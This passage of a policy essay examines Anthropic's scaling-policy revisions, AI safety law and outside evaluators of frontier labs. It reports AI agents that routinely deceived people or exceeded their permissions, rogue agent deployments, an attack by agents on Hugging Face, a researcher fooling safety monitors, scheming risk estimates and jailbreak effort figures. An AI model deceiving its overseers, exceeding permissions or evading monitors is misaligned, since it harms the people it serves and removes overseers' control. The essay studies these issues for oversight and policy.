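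The trial was still worth running because the company learned that it needed safeguards. A different result, such as 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, would have shown that they were unnecessary. The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that better tests will get governments and rival companies to agree, but a company also needs the results for its own decisions.

### Where a strict burden of proof worked

In May 2025, Anthropic placed the burden of proof on itself. It could not show that the risk was low, so it added safeguards without waiting for proof that the risk was high. Karnofsky counts the result as a partial success. He believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) without a policy much like the one it had.

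The work involved many parts of the company. Researchers developed the classifiers, and engineers built them into the systems that serve customers. Other staff handled complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decided who should get exemptions and made sure partners offering the models ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal justified all the effort.

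It is also unclear how much the effort improved safety. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work. Someone involved in the test Habryka had cited replied that the test concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's protections did not cover at the time. Getting past the biological filters had taken closer to 40 hours, and that weakness had since been fixed. A determined group could put in 40 hours, though it might attract attention while trying.

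Still, the episode is a clear counterexample to the claim that a strict burden of proof is unworkable. The burden worked because Anthropic could accept the consequence, which was to add filters and tighter security while it kept selling the model. Karnofsky's objections are much stronger when the consequence is that a company must halt.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy before it reached the thresholds that might have required a halt. The main changes below are based on GovAI's comparison and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

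| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm | Delay required in two situations that depend on competitors, optional otherwise |
| Next threshold for AI research | Fully automating an entry-level remote researcher's work | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
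| Case for safety at that threshold | Anthropic must write one | Anthropic recommends one for the whole industry |
| Protection against theft by states | Required of Anthropic at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Risk assessment | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on overall risk, covering some internal models |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Public but non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

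Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Its most important change was to separate what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should make a "strong argument" that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet such standards alone.

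Anthropic dropped the entry-level research threshold two weeks after saying that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, so this was not a sudden response to one model. But the timing was convenient, because Anthropic no longer had to rule out something that it might soon have been unable to rule out.

Anthropic has since revised the new threshold twice. In April, it clarified that the pace of AI progress itself has to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. If the effective computing power behind AI normally increased by a factor of nine each year, it would have to increase by a factor of 81. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI only prevents progress from slowing. AI could therefore be doing much of the research without reaching the threshold if other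 sources of progress were declining.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that reaches the research threshold. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protection is at least as good.

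Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies reach the threshold at about the same time and at least one of them is careless or secretive. This gap already matters, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, its most serious one. OpenAI had placed its newest model at the High level for AI self-improvement the same month, so Anthropic would have struggled to find clear evidence that no rival was close, and it probably had no duty to delay.

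### Safeguards that nobody can reach

Karnofsky's best example of an unreachable safeguard is protection against theft by the most capable governments. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require something close to this at higher thresholds, which the company's leaders thought its models might well cross within two years. RAND considers SL5, its highest security level, currently impossible and thinks reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the old requirement in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

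He found that the requirement did not motivate people. Staff could gamble on unlikely breakthroughs, or make small improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon. He compares this to a race, in which he says someone trying to beat their own record will run faster than someone trying to set a world record.

Promises that a company cannot keep can also mislead people outside it. Habryka recalls arguing that China would steal the weights of any very powerful model, and being told that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. He thinks people working on AI safety made poor strategic decisions because they believed such promises.

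This is a good argument for choosing safeguards that a company can build. But the company can still find out which attackers its existing safeguards would stop, and publish the answer. If it cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, that information is more important, because everyone else has to plan for a theft.

Sometimes companies cannot get the evidence they would need. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered what it would take to show that an AI company's lifetime contribution to existential risk was below about 0.25 per cent. He put the chance of a company managing this at under 20 per cent if, within four years, it built AI that outperforms top human experts. He thought the argument would require SL5 security and would have to address the risk of scheming.

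Greenblatt thought that even if all the evidence about scheming turned out well, which he considered unlikely, he would still put the chance that a model was scheming at about 3 per cent. The company would then have to cut the remaining risk twelvefold, from 3 to 0.25 per cent, by some other means, such as controls that work even on a scheming model. He thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that controls could not provide even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive. It is much easier to have a model that is 80 per cent likely to be safe than to know that a model is safe.

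Greenblatt's argument counts directly against one demand for evidence, that companies prove the risk is very low before going further. He expected companies to go ahead without that proof, and he thinks risk analysis is often more useful than a safety case when they do. Both require good evidence, but a safety case is supposed to reach a particular conclusion, while a risk analysis can conclude that the risk is 0.2 per cent or 20 per cent.

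Greenblatt also worries that some researchers are building tests that would support a safety case if they went well but would not change anyone's actions if they went badly. Such tests are of little use, which makes it difficult to separate the evidence from its consequences. But a company has many choices between carrying on as usual and stopping completely. It can limit which employees use a model, monitor it more closely, add filters or delay its release by a few weeks. Evidence that would not justify a two-year halt could easily justify one of these.

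### Pressure to find a model safe

Karnofsky, who saw the process from inside Anthropic, says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he would not want to write Risk Reports under those conditions.

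Even without a threat to the business, researchers may be biased if their task is to build a case for safety. A contributor quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* worries that writing a safety case encourages people to look for reasons why a model is safe.

METR criticised Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for it, but the pressure Karnofsky describes would produce this kind of error.

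Later events also give him some support. Karnofsky says the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own if it crossed the threshold for dramatically faster AI research. Version 3 kept a similar threshold but attached much lighter consequences to it, and nine months later the company announced that it had met the threshold. The lighter consequences may have made the announcement easier. But the evidence had also grown stronger, and METR had publicly questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the threshold, so the policy change may not have been the main cause.

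Even without a commitment to pause, Anthropic has reasons to play down risks. It still has to think about customers, regulators and, since its shares began trading in November, investors. In August, when no promise to pause was at stake, it told the public that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, while its private estimate was that the pace had increased by a factor of just under two. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's account should therefore want both milder consequences for bad news and survey writers and judges who have less to lose from the answer.

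His worry about people following the letter of a rule applies to evidence as well as to safeguards, since a developer can follow every reporting rule when the test itself is useless. But flexible goals have the same weakness. One of Anthropic's first Roadmap goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which it could achieve just by launching them. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had done so, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

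### Backlash and the lone pause

Karnofsky wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain". He fears that burdensome rules with modest benefits will divert safety-minded staff from more important work and make people dislike safety policies in general. This is mainly a prediction, and whether it holds depends on how burdensome the rule is. Publishing the score that would change a company's mind takes little effort. A large laboratory trial takes more, and a long halt could make a company lose its place in the industry.

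It also depends on public opinion, which had shifted by the end of the year. Karnofsky wrote in February that there was little political interest in strict regulation, but acknowledged that this might change. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a broad voter backlash against AI itself in the November midterm elections.

He thinks that if one company paused alone, some companies not far behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. Without strong evidence of danger, the company that paused would look deluded, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks that the leader in a race is best placed to propose a truce, and a company that has dropped out is no longer the leader. GovAI sees more value in a pause. It thinks a pause would have credibly signaled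 that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have led others to act.

Anthropic's old policy already made an exception for careless rivals. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to argue to the US government for regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the new policy goes further by letting Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold without those safeguards.

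Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed this exception. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when the company invoked the exception, and that other developers would conclude they could drop commitments that became inconvenient. GovAI adds that Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk, even if that was untrue. These points are reasonable, but they show that the old policy did not force Anthropic to hold back while reckless companies overtook it.

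Anthropic has since tried a short delay. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back its next model to improve its security and alignment. News reports differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic pushed back the model's training by at least six weeks. Johnson reports a six-week delay to its public release, along with limits on employees' use. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in general release. Amodei may have meant more than one delay, since Johnson quotes him on separate delays to public release and internal use.

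Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors did not seem to think a short delay would ruin the company. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. It is also too early to know whether competitors will benefit.

The length of a pause matters. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals and they keep up their pace, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead, while a two-year halt leaves it 21 months behind. Karnofsky was arguing mainly against the second kind of pause, so Anthropic's delay does not prove him wrong, but it does suggest that a company can impose real consequences for weak evidence without giving up its competitive position.

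Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry needs to slow down. Nolan reports that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company thinks it could wait if its competitors had to do the same. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

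### Broken promises

Critics of version 3 disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept its old promise to pause. GovAI was at first rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. It had never thought a pause very likely, and it concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow. But it still worried that other companies would weaken their policies without offering anything in return.

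The Future of Life Institute's index, by contrast, recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. Version 3 cannot be the only cause, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened parts of their policies in 2025. FLI also asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, which Anthropic could do without promising to pause.

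Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with trust. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its commitments, but that it still broke promises people had relied on. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, one of those employees, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he was describing what the policy required at the time, not promising that it would never change. Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable, but thinks Anthropic should never have published it.

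Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and that people should judge each change on its merits. He accepts that the company is responsible for having given the impression of a firmer commitment. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, who goes further and says that he and others showed poor judgement in how they presented the early commitments.

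The loss of trust is especially awkward for version 3 because it relies so heavily on what the company reports about itself. Readers who no longer believe Anthropic's promises may also doubt its reports. But reporting duties are at least easier to check than a promise to pause years later. Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August, within the six months the policy allows, and METR found faults in both reports.

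Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. A six-week pause may not qualify. Two days after Amodei's announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) still called the company's safety standard "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Which policies are emptier

A strict policy is empty if the company will rewrite it before having to obey it. Karnofsky does not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so in his view the old promise was already close to empty. A flexible policy can also be empty, if the company can comply by doing very little. He admits that version 3 has this weakness, because it requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap but does little to ensure that either is any good. He hopes outsiders will compare what different companies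 publish and that the companies will compete to look better.

The Roadmap has produced some results. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran from April to September. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that people could have noticed if the company had missed it. The standard for ending the November delay was less specific. Amodei said only that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

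Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, worries about "frog-boiling", in which danger grows gradually and, without a fixed line, never sets off an alarm. Karnofsky's grey zone makes this more likely, because a company could spend years there, with each new model only slightly more worrying than the last. A fixed threshold can still mark the change even if crossing it doesn't require a pause. It works less well if the company keeps revising the definition, as Anthropic has done with its research threshold.

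Companies can also make promises that they are able to keep. SaferAI's peer ceiling shows that many stronger commitments already exist, especially in governance. A company can set up a risk committee or appoint an internal auditor without having to achieve impossible security or pause development. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. Some of its peers' commitments might be harder for Anthropic to keep, but Karnofsky's argument gives no obvious reason to reject them.

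The same is true of most of the evidence critics have asked for. The immaturity of evaluation science is a fair reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a poor one for not fixing them a month ahead, when the company knows which model and tests it will use. Before its next Risk Report, due by the middle of February 2027, Anthropic could publish which test scores would make it raise its estimate of the risk. Greenblatt, who thinks companies should usually not pause alone, similarly advises people who disagree with him to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds.

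## Can outside review and law supply the missing standard?

A developer that writes its own safety policy usually also decides whether it has enough evidence to satisfy that policy. Governments have started to give these policies legal force, and some companies now let outside reviewers see internal evidence. Either change could let someone outside the company make part of that decision.

### A duty to follow one's own policy

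California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators, but the company decides what to say on each topic. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether they follow their framework.

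New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further by banning the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that test whatever the developer's policy contained, although it would first have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December under a deal to replace much of its text with provisions modelled on California's, and the ban was dropped.

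The European Union comes closer to setting a standard of proof. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Most leading developers have signed the code, but Meta refused. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, justify which levels they will accept and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risk acceptable, so the burden of proof is on them.

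The company still proposes what counts as acceptable, but the European Commission can disagree. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. California's attorney general can mainly ask whether a company did what it promised.

### Whether liability rewards vague wording

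Suppose one developer promises in its policy to add safety filters to any model that scores above 31 per cent on a virology test. Another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" after a holistic assessment. Both then release models that scored 40 per cent, without filters. The first developer has broken its policy, and therefore SB 53, but the second probably has not. The first developer's lawyers might well advise it to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

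The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but it is unclear how to count violations. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard might count as one violation, and a large developer could easily afford that fine. If each day counted separately, the maximum fine for six months would be about $180 million.

An early dispute over SB 53 was about ambiguous wording. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

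OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the safety report published with the model that a High rating in cybersecurity required the extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged that it complied, without an outside decision.

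OpenAI probably didn't choose the wording to avoid liability under SB 53, since it published the framework five months before California passed the law. xAI and Google DeepMind also softened their policies before the governor signed it. The law may still give companies a reason to keep vague wording. But it also requires them to explain material changes publicly within 30 days, and its ban on misleading statements makes it risky to sound stricter than they are.

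California seems to have issued no fines under SB 53 by early December 2026, but it sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's office was already investigating the attack, and it had announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with state law. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance.

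The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. If a court agrees, a vague safety policy may not protect a company that misleads or endangers people. But the court would judge the company after the harm, and it could rule against OpenAI without deciding how much evidence a developer needs before starting such a test.

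### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

Outside reviewers can look at the evidence before anything goes wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

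METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months.

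Some of the evidence came from real misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. METR did not know of any agents that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR thought current models would have great difficulty doing the same, because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

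METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit some reports for approval.

The companies still had a lot of influence. Any of them could have left the project without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the release of its information. They could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers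 learned that the monitoring systems varied in quality, for example, but could not easily use the report to pressure the company with the worst one.

Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California's complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The attack makes METR's warning about agents acting without permission seem more credible, but METR had no power to make any of the companies improve their monitoring.

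### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions.

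OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes narrower agreements that the company signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

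The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
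| Redaction | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None | None over a finding merely because it is unfavourable | No results about internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Reviewers need a protection like this because staff often know what a company has left out of its documents.

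Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, because nobody else outside the company can test them. Transluce will still send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

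Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had offered. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited its access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), other researchers thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

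Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve policies they studied promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. METR's terms with Anthropic come closest to such a promise, but they protect only METR. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

A company without a veto over a review can still redact much of its evidence. Anthropic did this to METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing, which they would not have known if Anthropic had blocked the whole review. But they had to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledged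 could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

### Grading how much an audit can establish

These arrangements differ so much that readers can't tell much from the phrase "independently reviewed" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making.

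| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a fuller view of company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

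METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than Transluce's six-week pilot does, though Brundage and colleagues wrote before either began. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to come with stated conditions and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. This would help with a problem in METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic, where a newer model was already in use by the time METR finished assessing the old one.

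The levels measure how well an auditor can check a company's claims, not how much risk the company may take. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer follows its policy even if the policy's thresholds are useless. Brundage and colleagues recognize that auditors need a standard to check against. They want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and to compare the company with regulations and industry best practice. They also propose a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that regulates the auditors of American public companies. The government would have final approval over its standards.

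Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit if audits are in demand. That is a reason to look carefully at who would set the standards, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking private evidence.

### Giving a government the power to refuse

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes laws based on five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside every frontier company. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without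 human involvement, perhaps through the waiting period between models that Amodei has suggested. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The testing proposal would make the biggest change to who decides, because a government could block a model's public release, or its internal training or use, if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The proposal goes well beyond SB 53, under which a company can lawfully release a dangerous model if its own policy allows it.

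But "unacceptable" raises the same difficulty as "significant" and "meaningful" in the companies' thresholds. It also matters who has the burden of proof. A company must provide evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, so inconclusive trials normally keep it off the market. Under a law that lets a regulator block a model only after finding an unacceptable risk, the regulator could not block a model whose test results were inconclusive. Models could spend years in Karnofsky's grey zone, so the burden of proof could matter more than the list of required tests.

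Amodei argues that self-regulation alone is not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others were safe. A law that bound every American developer would also weaken Karnofsky's objection that a company acting alone would fall behind, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei would address that gap with tighter controls on chips, data centres and stolen technology.

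Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thinks some Republicans may cooperate.

### Few reviewers, and little to measure against

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

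These ties have not stopped METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic several times, most recently about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of its Frontier Risk Report and some of its judgements about what to include.

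Evaluators can also depend on companies for money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot apart from computing costs and equipment, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation for the larger assessment it hopes to do in 2027. A legal right of access would make Transluce more independent than a different source of funding would.

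More reviewers with stronger rights would still need a standard to apply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the science lags behind the talk of auditing and verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. Even good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

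Cotra therefore wants investigators to spend less time checking companies' claims and more time producing new evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge whether the investigators did a good job, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Anthropic's approach relies more on trust, because it gives evaluators confidential information so they can share "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else.

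Some of that confidentiality is necessary, especially for information that would help an attacker. Protecting a company's lead is a weaker reason, and it can work against safety, since the redacted details could also help competitors build better monitors. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies already read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but rarely find enough detail to copy what works.
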